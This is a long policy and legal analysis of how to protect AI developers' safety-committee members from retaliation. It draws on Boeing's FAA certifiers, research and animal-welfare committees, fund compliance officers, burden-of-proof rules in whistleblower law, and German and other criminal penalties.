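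Certifiers have more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Boeing's chief executive cannot accept a risk and deliver an aircraft without the approval the law requires. This makes a certifier's refusal expensive and gives her managers a motive to change her mind.

In November 2016, while seeking certification of its 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its certifiers. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a letter to colleagues from DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the committee's investigation. The second figure suggests that many certifiers did not trust the company to protect them if they complained. The survey does not show that 39% approved something they should have rejected,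 since an employee can feel pressure without giving in to it.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House committee concluded that problems with the delegation system played "key contributing roles" (Claims Journal, 2020). This conclusion is broader than a finding that managers bullied certifiers into approving the aircraft. The FAA also told Boeing in letters in June 2019 and March 2020 that it was investigating possible undue pressure on certifiers.

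In August 2020, the FAA (2020) proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million, mostly over its plant in South Carolina. The agency alleged that some certifiers there had reported to managers outside the approved certification structure for more than a year and a half. It also accused managers of pressuring or interfering with certifiers, including during the inspection of a 787-9 in February 2020. It found that the certifiers had still made sure the aircraft were safe before issuing certificates. This is encouraging, but the FAA could more easily detect certifiers who resisted and complained than those who gave in and kept quiet.

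### The 2020 ban on interference

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under section 44742 of the federal transport code, reproduced by FindLaw, a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft who interferes with a certifier's work for the FAA breaks the law and personally faces a civil penalty. Congress also required the FAA to approve new certifiers individually, so Boeing can no longer choose them alone.

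The ban covers only two kinds of interference. One is giving a certifier other duties that conflict with her FAA work, and the other is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence her improperly. A manager who shouts at a certifier until she signs would clearly break the law, but one who gives her a poor performance review six months after a decision might not, because the review is quiet and comes too late to change the decision it punishes. The review could still affect her next decision, and those of any colleagues who hear about it.

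The law also requires certifiers to report interference to an office at Boeing, which investigates and sends the reports and its conclusions to the FAA. This provision does not entitle certifiers to compensation or a corrected review, though they may have a claim under a separate aviation whistleblower law.

A dispute at Boeing soon exposed these weaknesses. In 2022 two certifiers insisted that the company redo its analysis of the 777 and 787's onboard computer networks to comply with new FAA guidance. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. The FAA backed the certifiers, and after nearly six months of argument Boeing redid the analysis.

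In mid-2023 both engineers received negative performance reviews, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*. Their union, SPEEA (2024), alleges that the two reviews were identical and that the engineers' manager admitted rating them poorly because the 777 and 787 managers who had lost the argument asked him to. Boeing uses these reviews to decide on raises, promotions and layoffs. One engineer left the company. The other filed an internal complaint, and Boeing told him that the treatment he described met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the legal definition of retaliation. Boeing sent the FAA a report on the case but refused to show it to the union.

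Boeing denies the allegation. It said its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation or interference, according to a news report carried by Nordot. The FAA said in April 2024 that it was investigating the union's claims, Shepardson reported for Reuters. The union had an interest in publicising its version because it wanted the report for the remaining engineer's appeal. If the manager made that admission, it is strong evidence that the company punished both engineers for doing their job. Boeing could still be right that nobody committed "interference", because Congress defined the word narrowly.

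### What improved at Boeing, and what did not

The best evidence on conditions after the 2020 law is the FAA's February 2024 *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which presents the findings of a panel that Congress required the agency to set up. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff.

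In 2021 Boeing separated the management of certification from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom certifiers could ask for advice. The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, and that Boeing was now clearly telling certifiers that they were independent.

But Boeing had left managers in control of certifiers' careers. The panel found that certifiers could still face retaliation through their salaries and through furlough ranking, which helps decide whom the company sends home when work is short. Some said that after they raised concerns, their leaders' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they had not asked for. An engineer's ordinary supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA. Managers with power over pay and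 discipline could also investigate safety complaints from within their own reporting chain.

Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones, despite what the panel called the "on paper" change in structure. FAA staff also described cases of their own managers siding with Boeing and overruling certifiers without consulting them. A law against employer interference does not help a certifier if the regulator sides with the employer.

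The protection also discouraged frank discussion. Certifiers and the engineers whose work they checked told the FAA panel that they hesitated to talk to each other about compliance, because others could mistake a heated technical argument for interference. The same hesitation could do harm on an AI developer's safety committee, where a member needs the model's developers to tell her bluntly when she has misunderstood a test. They may keep quiet if they fear that she will report them.

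The interviews cannot show how common retaliation was, because the panel did not choose a random sample and some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working and received none, so it is unclear whether the share who perceived undue pressure had risen or fallen from 39% in 2016.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A senator had already complained that interference was still occurring, in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

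The FAA (2025) proposed penalties of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found that a Boeing employee outside the certification unit had pressured a certifier to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the certifier had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the rules. The penalties also covered hundreds of quality violations and matters related to the panel that blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. They equal less than half an hour of Boeing's 2024 revenue, which was about $66.5 billion.

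The FAA said the penalties it proposed were the maximum the law allowed, and it proposed them against Boeing rather than the employee who applied the pressure. The personal penalties in the 2020 law apply only to supervisors, so a colleague who applies pressure on a manager's behalf may escape them.

About three years after Congress banned such pressure, the certifier in this incident still faced open demands to put a deadline ahead of her own findings, even though there had been two fatal crashes and a great deal of public attention. This does not prove that the ban failed, because there might have been more such incidents without it. AI developers' safety committees have had no comparable disasters or public attention.

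### Research committees

American research rules explicitly protect committee members. If someone accuses a scientist of fabricating results in federally funded health research, the university may appoint a committee to investigate. Under Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the university must take "all reasonable and practical steps" to protect the members' positions and reputations. Retaliation includes any adverse action against a member for cooperating in good faith with the investigation. Members cooperate by carrying out their assigned duties impartially, which clearly includes voting on whether the scientist is guilty.

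This rule protects a vote better than anything in California's SB 53. It also avoids the argument that a person who raises a concern is only doing her job, because the rule protects doing the job. The protection has no end date, which matters because these committees usually disband when the case is over, and the scientist they found guilty may have powerful friends.

Lawmakers who copied the rule for AI developers would need to change its definition of good faith. Under that definition, a committee member loses protection if a personal, professional or financial conflict of interest with someone involved in the case influences her decision. At an AI developer, almost every employee owns shares, and many have friends on the team that built the model. A company could use this clause to challenge nearly any member it wanted to dismiss, so the law should specify which conflicts count and require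 members to declare them before the vote.

The main weakness of Part 93 is enforcement. The federal Office of Research Integrity can act against a university that breaks the rules, and in serious cases the university's funding may be at risk. But the rule does not give a committee member who suffers retaliation a right to sue, or set any compensation for her. Nobody appears to have counted how often universities retaliate against members, so it is hard to tell whether the threat to funding deters them.

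The rules on animal research give committees more power but protect their members less. Under the Animal Welfare Act regulations, a research facility's chief executive appoints a committee that must include a veterinarian and someone from outside the facility. Researchers need the committee's approval to begin an experiment, and managers cannot overrule a refusal. The committee can also suspend an experiment by majority vote. Its inspection reports must include any minority views, so a member who disagrees has an official record of her dissent.

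Section 2.32 of the regulations bans reprisals against committee members who report violations of the Act or its rules. It does not mention votes, so if a facility punished a member only for voting against a painful experiment, she would face the same difficulty as under SB 53, even though her committee can veto the experiment.

### Officers whom only the board can remove

Chief compliance officers of American mutual funds have a simpler protection. The company that manages a fund usually employs the fund's compliance officer, so she may have to report her own employer's misconduct. Since 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required the fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, to approve her appointment, pay and removal. The independent directors must also meet her without management present at least once a year, and the management company's staff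 may not coerce or mislead her.

The SEC gave the board control over the compliance officer's pay, which addressed the problem that Boeing left unsolved. The management company cannot quietly punish the officer with a small bonus, because directors who do not work for it must approve what she earns.

Other financial rules are weaker. For dealers in certain derivatives, the SEC requires a majority of the board to approve the compliance officer's pay and removal, but those directors may be executives of the company. EU law forbids large banks from removing their heads of risk management without the consent of the body that supervises the executives, but that rule alone does not control their pay.

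At OpenAI, the directors on the Safety and Security Committee could protect members of the Safety Advisory Group as a fund's independent directors protect its compliance officer. They could approve each member's pay and any proposal to remove her, and meet the group without executives present. An AI law should avoid a gap in the SEC's rule, which covers removal from the compliance post but does not expressly stop the management company from ending the officer's employment. Requiring the directors to approve a member's removal from the safety committee would do little to protect someone with $2.5 million in unvested equity if the company could still fire her without their approval.

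It is hard to tell how well board control works, because there seem to be no public figures on how often managers ask a board to remove a compliance officer or how often the directors refuse. In 2013 the SEC brought its first case for misleading a fund's compliance officer, but it involved deception, not retaliation. The defendant, a portfolio manager who had concealed personal trades, paid more than $350,000. Independent directors also rely on management for information, so a determined executive may be able to persuade them that a difficult officer is bad at the job.

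### Ending a member's influence without dismissing her

A company that cannot dismiss a committee member can wait for her term to end, which takes at most a year at OpenAI. EU institutions appoint data protection officers for three to five years and need the European Data Protection Supervisor's consent to dismiss them from the post, but not to let their terms expire. Germany's extra year of protection keeps the officer employed after she leaves the post but does not let her stay in it.

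A single long term would be better, because a member who cannot be reappointed has no reason to please the people who decide on reappointments. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve a single eight-year term. Eight years would probably be too long for an AI researcher, but three years, followed by a year of protection for her job and pay, might be reasonable. The committee would, however, lose good members as well as difficult ones when their terms ended.

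*Dissolving the committee* removes every member at once. In Germany, *Leistritz* shows that a company cannot get rid of a protected officer by outsourcing her work. The CJEU ruled on a more drastic case in 2014, though it involved a public official, not an employee. Hungary had abolished the office of its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, midway through his six-year term and created a new authority with a different head. The court held that this violated his independence, but it ruled more than two years after he lost the post and less than six months before his term would have ended.

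The law can also make the committee compulsory. An American laboratory that dissolved its animal research committee would have to appoint another before it could lawfully continue experiments on animals covered by the Animal Welfare Act. California's SB 53 does not require AI developers to have a safety committee, so OpenAI could abolish its Safety Advisory Group by amending its framework. A law that protected the members without requiring the committee to exist would give a frustrated company a reason to abolish the whole committee.

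A company may instead leave the committee alone and change whom its members report to. The FAA approves the reporting structure in advance and penalises departures from it, as it proposed to do in South Carolina. Boeing then reorganised, but the expert panel found that an approved structure does not guarantee that anyone follows it. A regulator could check by asking each committee member who last reviewed her performance and whom she would call if she found a problem. If the members name the head of the product team, their reporting lines have not changed in practice.

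The hardest tactic to prevent is appointing members who will agree with the company. Regulators have tried setting minimum qualifications, banning conflicts of interest, approving candidates and requiring outside members. These rules can catch obvious cases. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority fined a company €525,000 because its data protection officer was also a managing director of two firms whose work he was supposed to check. But an agreeable person with good qualifications and no formal conflict would pass all these tests.

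A committee's membership can greatly affect its decisions. The psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog asked animal research committees at 50 American institutions to review proposals that another institution's committee had already judged. In 2001 they reported that the two committees' decisions agreed no more often than expected by chance. Researchers who can choose their committee may therefore be able to get a different decision by choosing another one. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, demonstrated this in 2009 by submitting an invented, deliberately risky study of a surgical gel to three review boards for research on humans. Two rejected it, and the third, a private company that charged for its reviews, approved it.

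In August 2017, Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert for faulty sensors did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The company decided to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, and one of its certifiers agreed, according to the House Transportation Committee. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, but the FAA later said that it had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design. The certifier may have agreed because he sincerely thought the delay was acceptable, rather than out of corruption or fear. If so, protection from retaliation would have made no difference.

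## Who should have to prove why a member was dismissed?

The company should have to prove why it dismissed a member, at least when it does so during her term or soon afterwards. She seldom has access to evidence of the company's motives, whereas the company can record its reasons before it acts. But laws that make it easier for employees to prove their case differ so much that, on the same evidence, the member in the test case would win under some and lose under others.

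Most of these laws protect reports but not votes, so applying them to the test case requires assuming that lawmakers have extended them to safety committee votes.

### Why motive is hard to prove

Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, had better evidence than most employees who sue. His job resembled a safety committee member's because he had to give independent opinions that his colleagues might not like. He wrote reports for clients on securities backed by commercial mortgages, and US rules required him to certify that the reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his research, and he complained again in January 2012.

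According to the dissenting judge in the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), Murray's supervisor had given him a strong performance review. Yet two days before the second complaint, the supervisor suggested to his own boss that UBS dismiss Murray or move him to the trading desk, where Murray would not have to be objective. The desk would not take him, and UBS dismissed him less than four weeks later.

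UBS still had a plausible answer. It said it was cutting costs and had eliminated thousands of jobs, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025). The trial judge called the case one of the closest she had ever seen.

An AI developer would often have an even better reason to give for a dismissal, because many safety staff have probably broken some rule about confidential files. The company can enforce that rule against the member who voted for delay and ignore the same breach by everyone else. Poor performance is nearly as easy to cite, because committee work takes time from a member's own research.

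It can also be unclear whose motive counts. The jurors in Murray's trial sent the judge a note asking whether "UBS" meant the person with the final say, anyone who contributed to the decision, or even someone who merely thought, "I'm not fighting for him." The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about Murray's complaints had affected the decision because of them. That instruction would matter at an AI developer, where a personnel manager who has never heard of the vote might sign the dismissal letter after the head of product declined to defend the member.

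### Proving that the vote was decisive

Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence in the test case and thinks there is a 40% chance that the vote was decisive, meaning that the member would otherwise have kept her job. The judge sees a 20% chance that the vote contributed but the company would have dismissed her over the confidential file anyway, and a 40% chance that the vote played no part. The chance that the vote contributed is therefore 60%. Judges do not calculate like this, but the invented numbers make the rules easier to compare.

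The rule least favourable to the member requires her to prove that she would not have been dismissed without the vote. American lawyers call this "but-for" causation. The US Supreme Court applied it to age discrimination in 2009 and to retaliation claims under the main federal law on workplace discrimination in 2013. Employers still argue for it in other kinds of cases. Radiall (2026), a company that lost a jury trial over medical leave, called it the "traditional" standard and objected that the court had used a looser one.

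The vote does not have to be the only cause of the dismissal. If the company normally gives a warning for sending a file home, but dismissed this member because she had also voted for delay, her vote was decisive even though the file mattered too. But she must prove this on the balance of probabilities, which means a chance above 50%, and the chance that her vote was decisive is only 40%. She loses, even though her vote probably contributed to her dismissal.

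### Proving that the vote contributed

Congress adopted a more generous rule for airline employees in 2000 and used it again two years later in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The employee must first show that her protected act was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

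The member in the test case passes the first step, because there is a 60% chance that her vote contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The chance of that is also 60%, the sum of a 20% chance that the vote contributed but wasn't decisive and a 40% chance that it played no part. If clear and convincing evidence means a chance of at least 75%, she wins.

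No statute sets that percentage. In 1978 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in Brooklyn, asked his colleagues what the phrase meant, and those who gave a number put it between 60% and 75%. At 60%, the company might just succeed. At 75%, a member who has shown that her vote contributed to her dismissal will win if there is more than a 25% chance that it was decisive. The company can still win, for example by proving that it dismissed the last four people who sent similar files home.

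California already splits the burden of proof in AI whistleblower cases. Under SB 53, as archived in AGORA (2025), a covered employee must first show that her protected activity contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence.

The state's general whistleblower law has the same two steps. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint salesman said the company had dismissed him for reporting that his manager wanted slow-selling paint mixed to the wrong colour. The company said it had dismissed him for poor sales. The California Supreme Court held that the two-step rule applied, so he did not have to prove that the company's explanation was a pretext. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide by Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, says the ruling made such claims harder to defend.

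This would be the most valuable part of California's law to the member in the test case, because she may really have breached confidentiality, and a rule that required her to disprove the breach would then leave her without protection.

### What *Murray v. UBS* settled

A jury awarded Murray $903,300. UBS appealed, arguing that he should have had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, agreed. In February 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. An employer breaks the law if it treats a whistleblower worse because of her report, even if it feels no animosity towards her.

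The ruling would help a committee member whose managers like her. An executive might move her to another team because he sincerely thinks she would be happier somewhere less contentious. If he thinks so because of how she votes, his good intentions are no defence. She must still show that her vote was a reason for the move. According to Global Relay's *Murray v UBS*, Justices Alito and Barrett stressed in a separate opinion that such a reason need not be the only or even a principal one, but must have helped cause the decision.

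In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out the verdict for Murray again, by two votes to one. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The majority held that a report must actually help cause the dismissal. For example, a report may lead a company to consult its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower, yet play no part in its decision to dismiss them. The dissenting judge thought no reasonable juror would have misunderstood the instruction, and noted that the question the jurors asked was about UBS's decision to dismiss Murray.

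Claims Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Tossed Despite US Supreme Court Win* (2025) reported that UBS no longer had to pay the award or $1.77 million in legal bills. Murray appealed again, and the *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025) argued that eight other federal appeals courts used the broader definition. UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) replied that a contributing factor must have "a share in bringing about" the dismissal. In November 2025, more than thirteen years after Murray lost his job, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

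The courts therefore still disagree about the definition, which could matter if a company searches a member's files because of her vote and then finds a real breach. In *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016), a track foreman reported an injury, and while looking into it, the railway learned that he had taken railway ties and dismissed him for theft. A federal appeals court overturned the jury's verdict in his favour, although the railway might never have discovered the theft if he had not reported his injury.

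If an AI developer found the confidential file during a search that began the morning after the vote, it would cite *Koziara*. The member could answer that a railway has to investigate an injury, but a vote for more testing is no reason to search anyone's laptop. A law for safety committees should treat a search prompted by a vote as retaliation in itself.

### Presumptions based on timing

Some laws let an employee rely partly on the timing of her dismissal to prove retaliation. Under the law that protects US federal civil servants, she can prove that her report was a contributing factor by showing only that the responsible official knew about it and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

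In a harder version of the test case, there is a 45% chance that the vote contributed to the member's dismissal and a 30% chance that it was decisive. Under SB 53's rule alone, she would fail at the first step. Under the civil servants' rule, the six-week gap and her managers' knowledge of the vote would be enough to get her past that step. The company would then have to show a 75% chance that it would have dismissed her anyway, but could show only 70%, so she would win.

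California has a similar but weaker presumption. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) created a presumption in the employee's favour if the employer acts against them within 90 days of certain protected activities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), explains that the employer then only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason, although the bill's author said that the employer would have to prove one. The employee must then show that this reason is a pretext. Farella Braun + Martel's *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law*, a law firm's advice to employers, gives the same interpretation.

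On this reading, the company in the test case could end the presumption by producing the confidential file, and the member would again have to prove the company's motive. The presumption would mainly help employees whose employers offer no evidence of a reason for the dismissal, and companies with competent lawyers will almost always offer some.

It is also uncertain whether the presumption applies to SB 53. The Legislature put the presumption in Section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which lists the chapter containing the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53's protections are in a separate chapter that did not exist in 2023. But Section 98.6 also covers employees who exercise "any rights afforded them", and the legislative committee's analysis cites a court decision holding that this means rights under the Labor Code, which would include those in SB 53. A safety committee member who reports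 a violation of law could avoid this uncertainty by also suing under the general whistleblower law.

Japan has a longer presumption under amendments that are now in force, which Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency (2025) had scheduled for 1 December 2026. If an employer dismisses or disciplines an employee within a year of her report, a court will presume that it did so because of the report (Japanese Law Translation, *Act Partially Amending the Whistleblower Protection Act (summary)*). If she reported to an outside body, the year begins when the employer learns of the report. The law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu expects this to add materially to companies' burden (*Summary of the 2025 Amendments to the Whistleblower Protection Act*).

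The presumption could be especially powerful in Japan because courts there normally require a "high degree of probability" in civil cases, which means more than just over 50%. If the member had to prove that her vote contributed to her dismissal, even a 60% chance that it did might not be enough. The presumption makes the company meet that high standard instead, and neither a 40% chance that the vote played no part nor a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway seems sufficient.

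However, the Japanese presumption covers only dismissal and discipline, so an employee who loses a promotion or a project must still prove why. Her report must also concern conduct that the law covers, which Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) describes as conduct punishable under about 500 statutes. That would exclude many arguments about whether a company has tested a model for long enough. An employer can first dispute whether the law covers her report. In 2024 the governor of Hyogo prefecture identified an official who had accused him of bullying, denied that the whistleblower law covered the accusation, and suspended the official for three months, according to a newspaper article that Head Topics reposted.

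### A general presumption against the employer

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has no deadline. Under Article 21(5), an employee need only establish that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The presumption covers a smaller bonus as well as a dismissal. Australia similarly reverses the burden for members of health and safety committees.

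The member in the test case might do worse under this rule than under SB 53. A court could decide that sending a confidential file home is a duly justified ground if the company would have dismissed her for it anyway. The chance that it would have is 60%, which is enough if the court applies the balance of probabilities. The company would fail if the court instead followed the directive's preamble, under which the employer should show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. It would then have to prove that the vote played no part, and the chance of that is only 40%.

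| Rule | What the parties must prove | Result in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive vote | Member: the vote was decisive (40%, needs over 50%) | Company wins |
| Contributing factor | Member: the vote contributed (60%, needs over 50%). Company: it would have dismissed her anyway (60%, needs 75%) | Member wins |
| Timing presumption that ends when the company produces evidence of a reason | Member: the vote caused the dismissal | Member wins if contribution is enough (60%), loses if the vote must be decisive (40%) |
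| General presumption, strict reading | Company: the vote played no part (40%, needs over 50%) | Member wins |
| General presumption, lenient reading | Company: it would have dismissed her anyway (60%, needs over 50%) | Company wins |

The best rule for safety committees would require the court to presume that a member's committee work contributed to her dismissal if the company dismissed her during her term or within a year after it. The presumption would apply even if she had not yet voted. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

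A presumption of retaliation would be too broad if it covered every decision about a committee member's job. Managers assign projects and computing time every week, and it would be unreasonable to presume that every unfavorable decision was retaliation. For these smaller decisions, the member could reasonably be required to show that her committee work contributed. Pay could be an exception if the company had already named a comparison group of researchers, because a share grant well below the group's median could reasonably trigger the presumption.

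### What employers object to

Employers' most serious objection is that they will lose cases in which they did nothing wrong. UBS and its supporters made this argument to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Court answered that an employer is not liable if it proves that it would have treated an otherwise identical employee who had not blown the whistle the same way. Congress had deliberately given employers less protection than they have under other laws.

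That reply does not remove the problem. If 100 companies dismissed members on the same evidence as in the test case, the vote would have been decisive in 40 cases and played no part in another 40. All 100 companies would lose under the contributing-factor rule, including the 40 that ignored the vote, and all 100 would win under the decisive-vote rule, including the 40 that would have kept the member if she had voted for release.

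The choice between these errors depends on who can reduce them. A company that is really enforcing its confidentiality rules can often show when it discovered the breach, who investigated it and what happened to other offenders, and this evidence could raise its case from 60% to well above 75%. The member can do much less to improve hers. But some innocent companies will still lose, for example because nobody else has committed a similar breach that could be compared with hers.

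According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 497 because courts already consider timing. The coalition pointed out that judges have sometimes found a three-month gap too long to suggest retaliation, and that a pay rise or promotion in between can make retaliation less likely. These are good reasons to let employers rebut the presumption, which they can do. For example, a company that promoted a member after her vote would have strong evidence that it did not hold the vote against her.

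Employers also fear that bad employees will become impossible to dismiss. The committee's analysis gives the example of a worker caught stealing the day after she complains about unequal pay. The presumption applies to her, but the employer can easily refute it with evidence of the theft. Leaks are seldom as clear as theft, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 illustrates. But a judge could examine the evidence in private.

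If a presumption depends on how a member voted, someone who expects to lose her job for poor work could vote against the next release to gain protection. This would be unfair to the company and bad for the committee's decisions. A presumption that depends on holding a seat avoids this, because her vote would not affect her protection.

Some employers will respond by building a case for dismissal in advance. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel advises employers to document performance problems meticulously. This is sensible advice, but a company planning to retaliate could also use it, for example by starting to record every late email from its committee members. Courts should therefore ask when the company began keeping such records and whether it kept similar ones on comparable employees.

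### Do employees win more often when the burden moves?

The state senator who introduced SB 497 said that California's Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation claims, and she largely blamed the burden of proof. Her figure dates from before the bill's 90-day presumption took effect in January 2024.

Employees can still lose most cases under a favourable burden of proof. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has used the contributing-factor rule since 2002. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly found that in the Act's first three years employees won 3.6% of the claims that federal investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to administrative judges. Many of the claims before the judges failed on legal points, such as a missed deadline or an employer the Act did not cover. The Californian and federal figures come from different systems, so they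 are not a before-and-after comparison.

Even a proper comparison could mislead, because a new rule changes which claims people bring and which ones companies settle. Suppose employees file 100 claims under the old rule and win ten, with no settlements. Under the new rule, they file 150. Companies settle the 40 they are most likely to lose, and employees win eight of the remaining 110. The success rate among claims that don't settle has fallen from 10% to 7%, but 48 employees have received something instead of ten.

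A higher success rate would be equally hard to interpret, because it could mean that more victims of retaliation were winning or that more innocent employers were losing. The figures also leave out people who never complain. In a survey by the National Employment Law Project and the group that sponsored SB 497, 47% of California workers who had experienced a violation at work told nobody, and only 10% told a government agency.

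Researchers could learn more from the dates of dismissals. If Japanese companies start dismissing unusually many whistleblowers in the thirteenth month after a report, the presumption will have delayed retaliation without preventing it. AI developers' safety committees will probably produce too few cases for any statistical test, so lawmakers will have to rely on evidence from larger groups of employees.

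### The records a committee should keep

The evidence needed to decide the test case has to exist before the dispute begins. For each decision, a committee should record what managers proposed, which test results the members saw, how each member voted and why. Members should approve the minutes within a few days and be able to attach a dissent, so that nobody can change the record of the discussion after a dismissal.

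The record should also list who learned how each member voted. An employee normally has to prove that the manager knew about the vote, because a manager cannot have punished someone for a vote they did not know about. Secret ballots could protect members from their managers, but they would also let a company claim ignorance when an executive had correctly guessed how a member voted. Someone outside management could keep a sealed record of the votes and open it only if a member later claimed retaliation, though the member would still need evidence of what the executive suspected.

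If the company investigates a member, it should record the date, who asked for the investigation and why. If it dismisses her, it should give her its reasons in writing that day and be limited to those reasons in court. If it cannot produce a required record, the court should presume that the record would have helped the member unless the company shows otherwise.

The independent directors or an outside law firm should hold a copy of all this, because managers could otherwise delete or withhold it. This would also reduce leaks, since an employee who fears dismissal has a reason to take internal documents. Head Topics notes that Japan's new law gives no immunity to employees who take such documents to report wrongdoing. The member in the test case may have sent the file home to have proof of what the committee had seen. She would have had no need to if she had known that someone outside her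 managers' control already had a copy.

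## Do criminal penalties deter retaliation?

Criminal penalties probably deter little retaliation unless prosecutors use them, and German prosecutors almost never do. Germany is a useful example because it has long made it a crime to punish works councillors for their role, and its authorities have published enough figures to show at what stage cases end. Other countries have similar offences, and some campaigners want one for American AI developers. Fines from a regulator, or a narrower crime that does not depend on the company's motive, would be easier to enforce.

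### What the offences cover

The table compares six laws. The French entry concerns employers that dismiss a staff representative without the labour inspector's permission.

| Law | Protected act or role | Required intent | Who is liable | Maximum for an individual | Who can start a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Section 119 of the Works Constitution Act | Electing a works council, working for it or sitting on it | Deliberate interference | Individuals | One year in prison or a fine | Prosecutors, after a complaint from the council, election board, union or employer |
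| France, Labour Code | Sitting on a staff committee | Deliberate act, with no need to show a wish to harm | Individuals and companies | One year and €3,750 | Prosecutors, victims, unions |
| United States, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Giving a federal law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence | Intent to retaliate | Anyone | Ten years | Federal prosecutors |
| Canada, Section 425.1 of the Criminal Code | Giving law enforcers information about an offence | Intent to retaliate or to silence | Employers and people with authority over the employee | Five years | Mainly public prosecutors |
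| Ireland, 2022 whistleblower law | Reporting wrongdoing, including danger to anyone's health or safety | The report prompted the treatment | Employers, and managers who consented | Two years and €250,000 | Public prosecutors |
| Japan, 2025 amendments | Reporting certain offences | Dismissal or discipline because of the report | Individuals and companies | Six months or ¥300,000 | Public prosecutors |

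Only the German and French offences protect a role. If lawmakers extended either of them to AI developers' safety committees, it would cover the vote in the test case. The other four laws would protect the member only if the member had first reported something.

The American offence has the longest maximum sentence but would seldom apply. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to protect people who tell federal officers about a possible federal crime, and releasing a model after too little testing usually isn't one. Gitau and colleagues point out that the offence does not cover reports to Congress. It does not cover a letter to California's Attorney General either.

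Under Section 1103 of California's Labor Code, an individual who violates the state's general whistleblower law can already be jailed for up to a year, and a company can be fined up to $5,000. An executive who dismissed a committee member for reporting a violation of law to the Attorney General could be committing this crime. But the penalty does not apply to SB 53's own ban on retaliation, which is in a different chapter of the code, so an executive who dismissed her for reporting a catastrophic danger that broke no law would not be committing this offence.

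It is hard to tell how often prosecutors use these laws. Prosecutions of employers under the American and Canadian offences appear to be very rare, but there seems to be no official count of either. French courts do convict employers of obstructing staff representatives, though many of these cases concern a failure to consult the committee rather than retaliation against a member. Ireland's offence dates from January 2023 and Japan's took effect only this December, so neither has much of a record.

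### Where German cases stop

Section 119 covers obstructing a works council election, disrupting a council's work, and disadvantaging or favouring a member because of her office. Prosecutors can act only on a complaint from someone entitled to make one, according to *Betriebsratswahlen besser schützen* (2026), a motion in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states.

Employers who obstruct works councils rarely face a criminal complaint. *Behinderung von Betriebsratsgründungen durch Arbeitgeber* (Behrens, 2026) reports on the WSI's 2023 survey, in which union officials said that employers had tried to obstruct 21% of first-time works council elections between 2020 and 2022. Someone filed a criminal complaint in only 6% of the cases of obstruction. Berlin's government said it did not know why complaints were so rare, but mentioned the common explanation that representatives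 have to keep working with the employer and do not want to damage the relationship. A safety committee member who hopes to stay at her company would have the same reason to avoid the police.

A dismissed works councillor cannot file the complaint herself. Only the council, the election board, a union with members in the workplace or the employer can file it. If an employer stops an election before there is a board, and no union has members in the workplace, the employer may be the only party entitled to complain. Under a similar rule at an AI developer, the member in the test case could depend on the six colleagues who outvoted her to file a complaint.

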